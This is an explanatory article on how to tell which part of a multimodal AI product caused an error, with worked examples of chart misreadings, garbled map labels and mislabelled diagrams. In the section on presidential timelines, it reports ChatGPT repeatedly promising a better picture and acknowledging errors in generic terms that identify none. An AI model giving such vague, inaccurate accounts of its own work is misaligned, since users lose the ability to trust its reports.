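| Test | Text-only V4-Flash, ignoring images | V4-Flash with vision | Claude Opus 4.8 |
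|---|---|---|---|
| ApexBench | 26.2 | 36.5 | 39.4 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 25.2 | 27.3 | 25.7 |

The text-only model reached 72% of the vision model's score on ApexBench and 92% on Agents' Last Exam, where it came within half a point of Opus 4.8. Many of the tasks could evidently be done without the images, so a model's rank on Agents' Last Exam is weak evidence of how well it sees.

The table cannot show exactly how much vision added, because DeepSeek also trained the vision model further. On seven tests without images, that model scored an average of 2.6 points higher than V4-Flash, and its largest gain was 5.6 points. The 2.1-point gain on Agents' Last Exam could therefore come entirely from better text skills. The 10.3-point gain on ApexBench is larger than any gain on the text tests, so images probably helped there. Testing the vision model with the images withheld would show how much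 they helped.

In their exam study, Requena and colleagues also tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek without the pictures, and neither did significantly worse. Most of these questions therefore could not test whether the products used the pictures, so the result does not prove that they were unable to.

When the tester withholds images, a model may reply that the user forgot to attach a picture. Counting every such reply as wrong makes the score without images too low and the benefit of vision look too large. The tester should therefore tell the model that no image is available and that it must give its best answer. In a useful second version, the tester replaces each image with one from a different question, so the model receives the usual kind of input without the relevant facts. If an agent can run code, the tester must also remove the image from the agent's files, because even a text-only model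 might read it with OCR software.

### Cropping, zooming and code

Some assistants can crop or enlarge part of a picture, or write code to measure it. This can help because the core model often receives a reduced copy of the image. DeepSeek's API shrinks large images to about the pixel count of a 1,300 by 1,300 image. A 4,000 by 3,000 phone photo has about seven times that many pixels, so its height and width shrink to about 38% of the original, and digits 20 pixels high become about 7.5 pixels high. A 1,000 by 1,000 crop around the Saturday column is below the limit, so its digits stay 20 pixels high.

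These limits change between versions. CnTechPost reported that DeepSeek's image mode used about 90 tokens for an 800 by 800 picture in May 2026. The August API allowed up to 384 tokens per image, and the current one allows up to 1,024. A failure to read small print in May is therefore weak evidence about whether the product can read it in December.

A tester can crop the picture by hand to separate how well the model reads an image from how well it uses the cropping tool. If the model reads the time correctly from the hand-made crop, the original error probably came from lost detail or from the clutter around the digits. If it then fails when given the whole photo and a cropping tool, it may have cropped the wrong area or not used the tool at all. If it misreads even the hand-made crop, the lack of zoom was not the main problem.

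Published comparisons often change the model's training along with its tools. Gou and colleagues list scores for DeepEyes-7B, which calls tools to improve its perception. They also list scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B without tools, both as released and after reinforcement learning on visual problems.

| Model | MathVista | MathVision | MathVerse | WeMath | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | 70.3 | 25.8 | 41.0 | 34.4 | 46.1 |
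| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after further training, no tools | 74.2 | 29.7 | 44.8 | 41.0 | 48.1 |
| DeepEyes-7B, with tools | 70.1 | 26.6 | 47.3 | 38.9 | 47.7 |

DeepEyes beat the released Qwen model on four of the five tests, but a model given further training without tools beat DeepEyes on every test except MathVerse. DeepEyes's gains over the released model may therefore not come from its tools. The models are small and date from 2025, and tools may help more with crowded photos than with mathematics problems. To measure the tool's effect, a tester should run one model on the same images with the tool on and off.

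Small differences between published scores should also be treated with caution. Gou and colleagues reported a WeMath score of 34.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while Wu and colleagues reported 30.9, although both used the same evaluation software. Different scoring rules or judges could explain the gap. A three-point gain from a tool would therefore mean little if the scores with and without the tool came from different papers.

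Whether a tool counts as part of the ability depends on the claim. For a product claim, it counts if ordinary users have it, and for a best-combination claim, any available tool counts. A core-model claim is harder to judge because tools differ in how much of the task they do. Cropping adds no information to the user's photo, and the model has to choose where to crop, so it seems fair to credit the model with the result as long as the report mentions the tool. An OCR program or a reverse image search does some of the recognition itself, so the result should be credited to the model and tool together. Code falls between these cases, because a model that writes a program to count red pixels chooses the method but leaves the counting to the program.

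### Diagnosing one wrong answer about a chart

Suppose a line chart shows monthly passengers on two bus routes, with route 12 in blue and route 40 in orange. A user asks in which month route 40 overtook route 12. The lines cross in June, but the assistant answers May.

The tester should first repeat the question several times in new chats. If the assistant usually answers June, May was an occasional error, and a single further test could easily mislead. If it keeps answering May, four changes help to locate the problem, each in a new chat and with several repetitions:

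1. Attach the chart and ask for a plain description, including each line's approximate value for every month. Leave out the original question, so that the assistant does not adjust the description to fit an answer.
2. Remove the chart and supply a correct description with the original question. The description should list the monthly values without mentioning which line is higher or where they cross.
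3. Ask the question with neither the chart nor a description, and tell the assistant to give its best guess.
4. Attach the chart again and ask about something a caption would almost never mention, such as which line is drawn on top where they cross.

| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | Wrong values around May and June | The assistant probably misread the chart |
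| Plain description | Right values | It can read the chart, but may not have done so when answering |
| Correct description supplied | June | The core model can do the reasoning once it has the facts |
| Correct description supplied | May | The reasoning is faulty, whether or not the assistant also misreads the chart |
| Image withheld | Usually May | The original answer may have come from expectation or the wording of the question |
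| Image withheld | Usually June | The right answer is guessable, so giving it would not show that the assistant read the chart |
| Image withheld | Different months | The chart probably influenced the original answer |
| Unusual detail | Right on several such questions | Detailed visual information is available to the part that answers |
| Unusual detail | Wrong | That part may have only text or a caption, or the detail may be too small |

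The results are most useful together. If the assistant describes the chart incorrectly but answers June when given a correct description, the original error was very probably a misreading. If it misreads the chart and still answers May when given the correct values, it has two problems, and better vision alone would not fix the answer.

One question about an unusual detail is not enough, because an assistant guessing between two lines is right half the time. With five questions of four options each, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is about one in 1,000. If the assistant gets them wrong, the tester can enlarge that part of the chart and ask again. If it then answers correctly, this suggests that resolution was the problem. If it still fails, the result is more consistent with the assistant working from a caption or extracted text.

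Asking the assistant to look again does not replace these steps. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a model rechecked the image during its reasoning and made the same mistake. A second look by the same model is not independent evidence, so a confident confirmation of the first reading should not count as a correct description.

The results are hardest to interpret when an assistant describes a chart correctly and answers correctly from supplied values, but answers the same question wrongly from the chart. It has shown that it can read the chart and reason from the values, but not that it does both when answering the question. A request for a description directs the model to every value, while a question about one month may lead it to skip most of them. In some products, an image reader might write the description while another model answers the original question.

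RAPID provides evidence that training a model to write better image descriptions need not improve its own answers. Gou and colleagues trained their image reader to write captions that were useful to another model, and the combined system's average score rose from 50.5 to 53.2. When the reader had to answer by itself, its average was 44.7 with the caption training and 45.9 without it. The researchers attribute this small drop to slight forgetting during training.

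The tester can find out whether the assistant uses the lines by changing them. The lines might cross in April in one copy of the chart and in August in another, with the title, labels and colours unchanged. If the answers change to match the month of the crossing in several copies, they depend on the lines. If the assistant describes each copy correctly but keeps answering May, it can read the values but is not using them to answer.

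## Telling what a model knows from what it can draw

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, The Register asked ChatGPT for a map of the United States with each state named. The states had the right shapes, but Oregon appeared as "Onegon", Oklahoma as "Gelahbrin" and Minnesota as "Ternia". Only Montana and Kansas were labeled correctly. The linguist Mark Liberman, who quotes the article in Language Log's *Chain of thought hallucination?* (2025), tried the same prompt the next day. The new map was somewhat better but still labeled North Dakota "MOROTA" and Florida "FEORDA". Liberman also asked for a written list of the states with their capitals and areas, and ChatGPT got everything right.

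The Register presented the map as a result for GPT-5, which was supposed to reason better and make fewer mistakes than earlier models. According to Language Log's *More of GPT-5's absurd image labelling* (2025), the writer Gary Smith similarly took a badly labelled drawing of a possum as evidence against ChatGPT's "PhD-level expertise". Both pictures show real failures of the product, but whether they are failures of GPT-5 depends partly on which model drew them.

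### The model behind the GPT-5 maps

In August 2025, ChatGPT was very probably still drawing with the GPT-4o image generator, which had come out more than four months before GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) says the company built its most advanced generator into GPT-4o in March of that year. In a later system card, OpenAI numbers that generator 1.0 and names only one other version, 1.5, before Images 2.0. Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2* dates version 1.5 to December 2025.

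OpenAI's developer documentation fits this. It lists GPT-5 among the models that can call the image tool, but the model that draws "is always a GPT Image model". The page describes the API in June 2026, so it is only indirect evidence about ChatGPT in summer 2025.

GPT-5 therefore probably did not draw the letters in "Onegon". But the generator may still have known the state names, since OpenAI had built it into GPT-4o, a language model that could also list the fifty states. A model can know how to spell a word and still fail to draw it legibly. When the generator launched, OpenAI's team told The Verge that it tended to make mistakes on very small text, and a map with fifty state names contains a lot of small text.

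Outside testers can no longer check whether the old generator could letter the names correctly if given a complete list, because OpenAI has shut down gpt-image-1, the version it sold to developers. They may still be able to test GPT-5 with a newer generator. OpenAI writes that GPT-5 and newer models should support the image tool, so a tester could have GPT-5 request the same map from a 2026 generator. A correct map would show that GPT-5's part of the work was good enough for the newer generator, but not that the original request was good, because a better generator can make up for a vague prompt.

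### Eight timelines of the presidents

The critics had a better case with a timeline of US presidents. The Register's version had only 26 presidents, and the fourth was "Willian H. Brusen", listed as living in the White House in 1991. Liberman's had no years and included "EDWARD WIERDL". ChatGPT then acknowledged that the timeline contained "incorrect and fictional names" and offered to do better. The second attempt included "TRUMPP JOE", and Liberman gave up after the eighth attempt. The critics could fairly ask why GPT-5 did not correct the names if it could tell they were wrong.

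GPT-5 could rewrite its prompt but could not improve the image generator. If the generator could not reliably letter more than forty names, rewriting the prompt would not have helped much, and eight failures in a row are about what we would expect.

The choice of tool is harder to excuse. A timeline of presidents is mostly text, and GPT-5 could have written it as a list, or written a short program to draw it, with every name spelled correctly. According to OpenAI's documentation, the core model decides when and how to generate an image. Kenny Easwaran commented on Language Log that GPT-5 was supposed to be better than earlier models at choosing tools but apparently still wasn't very good at it. GPT-5 also offered a better picture and then failed again, which suggests that it was poor at predicting what its tool could do, although OpenAI's hidden instructions may have encouraged such offers.

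The acknowledgement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the remarks that Language Log quotes are general and do not identify any wrong names. A model that had learned that image generators misspell things could write the same remarks about any timeline, including a correct one. Liberman could have checked this by uploading an accurate timeline and asking whether it had errors.

The maps are therefore poor evidence of what GPT-5 knew about geography, while the timelines are some evidence that it used its tools badly. Both count fully as failures of ChatGPT as a product.

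### OpenAI's image models since DALL-E 3

ChatGPT's image generator has changed at least five times since early 2025, usually on a different schedule from its core model.

| Released | Name | How it draws, as far as OpenAI or reporters have described it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | DALL-E 3 | The language model writes a prompt and a separate diffusion model draws the picture |
| March 2025 | 4o image generation (gpt-image-1 for developers) | OpenAI built it into GPT-4o; it produces the picture in sequence, like text |
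| December 2025 | Images 1.5 | An improved version |
| April 2026 | Images 2.0 | An optional thinking mode adds reasoning and web search |
| September 2026 | Images 2.5 | OpenAI claims more accurate infographics |
| November 2026 | Images 2.6 | The image model plans before it draws, and developers can set how much |

ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the GPT-4o generator replaced DALL-E 3 as the default. Before that, anyone who judged GPT-4o's drawing from ChatGPT was judging DALL-E 3's, which could make GPT-4o look less capable than it was. Willison (2025), in *Introducing 4o Image Generation*, recalled that OpenAI had shown impressive examples of GPT-4o's image output in May 2024 but took more than ten months to release it.

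Before GPT-5, a user could chat with GPT-4o and get a picture from a generator inside the same model. Once GPT-5 became the core model, the picture came from a generator that OpenAI had built into GPT-4o. An announcement that a generator is native to one model therefore does not show that it is native to the next model in the same product.

OpenAI has disclosed less about the later generators. In its system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5, it does not state whether the generators use diffusion, which language model, if any, they build on, or whether they share parameters with ChatGPT's core model. It is also unclear which model does the thinking in thinking mode. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* describes an image model with reasoning capabilities that can search the web and verify its outputs. OpenAI writes that the mode uses "our reasoning stack", which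 could be one model or several, to turn a basic prompt into a finished picture.

The safety results for Images 2.0 suggest that thinking matters a great deal, whichever model does it. OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts to provoke pictures that break its rules. Counting pictures that a filter would later have caught, 22.0% of the results broke the rules without thinking and 6.7% did with it. OpenAI attributes the difference to training the thinking model to turn harmful requests into safe ones. If both modes draw with the same model, which OpenAI does not state, the improvement came from changes to the request rather than from the drawing.

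The image models also have knowledge of their own. The heise online article *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reports that Images 2.0's knowledge extends to December 2025. For Images 2.5, OpenAI took biology and cybersecurity questions from its tests of language models and had the image models draw their answers. Each picture had to show the working and a final answer, but OpenAI graded only the answer. Neither model reached the "High" risk threshold, but OpenAI published no scores. This kind of test measures knowledge and the ability to draw text together, because a model that knows the answer but garbles it gets the same mark as one that doesn't know it.

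A fact in a ChatGPT picture can therefore come from the core model's prompt, a web search or the image model's training.

With Images 2.6, developers can partly separate planning from drawing. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* describes a complexity setting, which controls how much the image model plans, and a quality setting, which controls fine detail such as small lettering. If labels point to the wrong places at low complexity but the right ones at high complexity, poor planning was probably the cause. If the labels are in the right places but hard to read, raising the quality is the better test. Each comparison needs many pictures. In OpenAI's example, a "CHAMPIONS" sign is in front of a football team at low and medium complexity but in the stands at high complexity. There is only one picture at each level, so the change could be chance. Developers also cannot read the plan, because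 GPT-Image-2.6 does not provide a summary of its reasoning.

### What the revised prompt reveals

A tester who uses the API can see one important step that ChatGPT's users usually cannot. A request for a picture goes through these stages:

1. The developer sends the user's words and names two models. In OpenAI's current example, the core model is GPT-6.2 Astra and the image model is GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst.
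2. The core model decides whether to call the image tool, unless the developer forces it to.
3. If it calls the tool, it rewrites the user's words as a new prompt.
4. The image model draws a picture from the new prompt and any images supplied with it.
5. The API returns the picture together with the new prompt, in a field called `revised_prompt`.

The revised prompt is text passed from one model to the other, so the tester can read it, like the saved transcript in a voice cascade. Suppose a user asks for a map of the three states on the US Pacific coast, with their capitals. Oregon's capital is Salem, but a model could easily give Portland, the state's largest city, by mistake.

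| Revised prompt | Picture | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Oregon, capital Portland" | Portland | Core model |
| "Oregon, capital Salem" | "Onegon" and "Salam" | Image generator |
| "Oregon, capital Salem" | Salem, but inside Washington | Image generator, unless the prompt described the layout badly |
| "Label each state and its capital" | Portland | Image generator supplied the wrong fact after the core model left it out |
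| "Oregon, capital Portland" | Salem | Core model made an error that the image generator happened to correct |

When the prompt leaves out the facts, both models contribute to the error. The image generator supplied the wrong city, but the core model could have written the right one into the prompt. This may have happened with the GPT-5 maps, since "a map of the USA with each state named" looks like a complete request. The maps were published without the revised prompts, so we can't tell.

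To test the image generator alone, the tester can write a prompt with every fact correct and send it through OpenAI's Image API, which takes prompts directly. This serves the same purpose as giving a language model a gold transcript. If the generator still draws "Onegon" in most of 20 attempts, the core model's prompt was not the main problem.

The revised prompt may not be everything the image generator receives. The tool also accepts pictures, and in the forum thread *Responses API*, a developer concluded from another user's reply that OpenAI passes the whole chat to the image model. That is a customer's interpretation, not OpenAI's description, but details do seem to carry over between pictures. A reader of Language Log accidentally asked ChatGPT for a "posse" with labelled body parts and got five men in hats. After the reader corrected the word to "possum", ChatGPT drew a possum in the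 same style of hat, with a label for boots it wasn't wearing. The core model may have put these details into the new prompt, or the generator may have worked from the earlier picture. Starting a new chat for each picture keeps details from carrying over.

Since Images 2.5, ChatGPT users have been able to share a picture with its prompt, but this is not a substitute for the API record. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes the feature as sharing "prompts you've used", which suggests that the shared prompt is the user's wording and not the core model's.

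If no picture arrives, the cause may be a filter rather than either model. OpenAI checks the prompt, any uploaded images and the finished picture. When one of these checks blocks a request, the API's error may include the stage, "input" or "output". A tester should record blocked requests separately, because a block at the output stage means that the generator did produce a picture.

xAI's tool also records the prompt that Grok wrote for the image model, Grok Imagine, which xAI describes as useful for debugging. In xAI's example, the user asks for a corgi surfing a big wave "in the style of a Japanese woodblock print", and Grok passes on nearly the same words. The record's ID also begins with different letters for a new picture and for an edit, so the tester can tell whether an earlier picture influenced the result.

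Grok can search the web before it draws. In another example, the user asks for a poster of the team that won the most recent World Cup. The record contains the search, a written answer with citations, and then the image call with its prompt. If the poster shows the wrong team, a tester can see whether the search returned a wrong result, Grok misread a correct one, or Grok Imagine did not follow the prompt.

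### The State Department's map of Africa

Without such records, even a glaring error can be impossible to trace. Reuters' *US government map of Africa mislabels every country at global conference* (2026) describes a slide that the US State Department showed at an AIDS conference in Rio de Janeiro in July. Every country named on the map was in the wrong place. Nigeria was landlocked in the Sahara, Mozambique was in the Horn of Africa, and Ivory Coast was on the wrong side of the continent. Reuters found a watermark showing that the image was made with OpenAI's tools. The State Department took "full responsibility" and said a team member had hastily changed the slides. OpenAI said it was investigating.

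The outlines on the map did not match any countries. A commenter on Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) compared them with an atlas and suggested that they were drainage basins, areas of land that drain into one river or lake. Lake Victoria lay in the middle of "Uganda", Lake Malawi ran through "Côte d'Ivoire", and "Nigeria" roughly matched the basin of Lake Chad. If this is right, the picture combined a fairly accurate map of drainage basins with correctly spelled country names.

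Which part of the system made the mistake, if any, depends on where the basins came from. Another commenter assumed that the staff had taken a map of drainage basins and asked AI to label it. Liberman replied that OpenAI's program had apparently chosen the map. If a person uploaded the wrong map, the first mistake was human, though a good assistant should have pointed it out. If the core model found the map through a search, the core model chose badly. The image generator may also have been given a good prompt and drawn the basins without a source map.

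The watermark cannot settle this, because it does not reveal the prompt or which of OpenAI's models were involved. ChatGPT had used Images 2.0 since April, with or without thinking, while developers could still choose among four GPT Image models, including the one from early 2025. If the staff used an app built on the Image API, there may have been no core model. Someone may also have moved or added labels in the slide software afterwards. The evidence supports the claim that someone made the map at least partly with an OpenAI image tool. A more specific claim would need the original conversation or the API record.

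Liberman took the map as a sign that AI systems "still can't label diagrams". The map shows that at least one OpenAI tool could contribute to a terrible map in 2026, but not how often this happens. People noticed it because it was so wrong. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that its tools were producing 4 billion images a week by November, so even a very low error rate would produce many bad maps.

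### The same facts as a list, as code and as a picture

A tester can learn much more by asking for the same facts in several formats. For a map of Africa, the tester might choose ten countries and make each request below in a new chat, with web search off.

The assistant writes a list of each country's capital, its neighbours and whether it has a coast. The list includes neighbours because a list of capitals and areas, like the one GPT-5 gave Liberman, does not show whether the model knows where the countries are.

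**Drawing code.** The assistant writes the map as SVG, a text format that describes shapes and labels by their coordinates, with a dot and a name for each capital. The tester sets the scale in advance:

x = 10 × (longitude + 20)

y = 10 × (40 − latitude)

Longitudes west of Greenwich and latitudes south of the equator are negative. Abuja, the capital of Nigeria, lies at about 9° north and 7.5° east, so its dot belongs at x = 275 and y = 310. Maputo, the capital of Mozambique, lies at about 26° south and 32.6° east, so its dot belongs at x = 526 and y = 660. A tester can measure each error exactly instead of judging the map by eye.

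**A picture.** The assistant draws the map with its image generator, and the tester saves the revised prompt if there is one.

The core model has to write the code as text. OpenAI's Image API can also return SVG files, but OpenAI says the API first creates a reference picture and then uses a second, unnamed "authoring model" to produce the SVG, so a mistake in the file could come from either step. The tester should also reject code that loads a ready-made map, because the map's publisher would have supplied the positions.

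Spelling and position need separate marks because they can fail separately. The GPT-5 map had bad spelling on well-drawn states. The possum had correct words, but the line from "nose" led to a leg and the line from "tail" led to a foot. The African map also had correct words in the wrong places. For position, the three formats can be read like this:

| List | Code | Picture | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
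| Right | Right | Wrong | The core model knows the facts and can place them; the fault lies in the prompt it wrote or in the image generator |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The core model knows the facts in words but has trouble turning them into a layout; the generator may be weak too |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The image generator is better at maps than the core model is at coordinates |
| Wrong | Wrong | The same error | The core model probably lacks the fact and passed its mistake on |
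| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The image generator probably supplied the fact |

If the list is wrong but the code is right, the core model may have made a careless mistake, and the tester should repeat both. The tester should also repeat the pictures, because The Register and Liberman used the same prompt a day apart and got noticeably different maps.

Results for the GPT-5 maps are available in only two of the three formats. The list was right and the picture was wrong, so the model knew the names but may still have had trouble with layout. The third format, code, would have tested that.

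In the last step, the tester uploads the picture to another new chat and asks the assistant to write down each label, describe where it points, and only then identify any mistakes. Asking "What is wrong with this map?" would encourage the assistant to report a mistake even if there were none. The tester should also upload a correct map and one with two labels swapped.

If the assistant finds the real errors and accepts the correct map, the product could have caught its own mistake before showing the picture but didn't. A company could fix that by adding a check, without a new core model or a new generator. If the assistant misses the errors, it may have misread the picture or may not know the facts, and the list shows whether it knows them. If it objects to the correct map as well, its complaints are weak evidence that it can spot errors, as are general remarks like those about the presidents.

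Asking the assistant to label a picture that the tester supplies is a useful extra test. When Liberman uploaded an image in September 2025 and asked for labels, ChatGPT "did OK", although a commenter pointed out that it had labelled an empty spot as a hand. If an assistant labels supplied pictures well and its own pictures badly, the difficulty probably lies in drawing and labelling at the same time. One uploaded image isn't enough to establish this, and ChatGPT may have used a different tool to add the labels.

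### Measuring how often labels are right

OpenAI has claimed improvements in this area but has not published an error rate for labelled diagrams. In September 2026 it wrote that pictures containing real-world information had "more accurate content" in Images 2.5, and the system card mentions better infographics. OpenAI still warns in its current guide that the image models can struggle to place text precisely and to arrange elements in structured layouts, and its prompting guide advises users to verify the labels and facts in diagrams.

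Testers who need an accuracy figure therefore have to measure it, and they should report it both per label and per picture. If each label is right with probability p, independently of the others, a picture with n labels is completely right with probability pⁿ. With 99% accuracy per label, a map of ten countries would be flawless 90% of the time, but a map of fifty states only 61% of the time. With 95%, fewer than 8% of the fifty-state maps would be flawless, yet a company could truthfully advertise the generator as 95% accurate.

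In practice the labels are not independent. If the outline is a map of drainage basins, all its labels can be wrong at once. Suppose a tester checks 30 maps with ten labels each and finds no errors. The tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 10% of maps contain an error, but not that fewer than about 1% of labels are wrong, because that would require the 300 labels to be independent.

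The tester should also vary the number of labels. In the same month that ChatGPT mislabelled possums, cats and hands, another reader of Language Log asked for a possum with one arrow pointing to the centre of its left eye and thought ChatGPT did remarkably well. A test with one, five, ten and fifty labels would show where accuracy starts to fall. The tester should keep the prompts, revised prompts and pictures, because the generator may be gone when someone wants to repeat the test. By December 2026, OpenAI had shut down every GPT Image model older than gpt-image-2.
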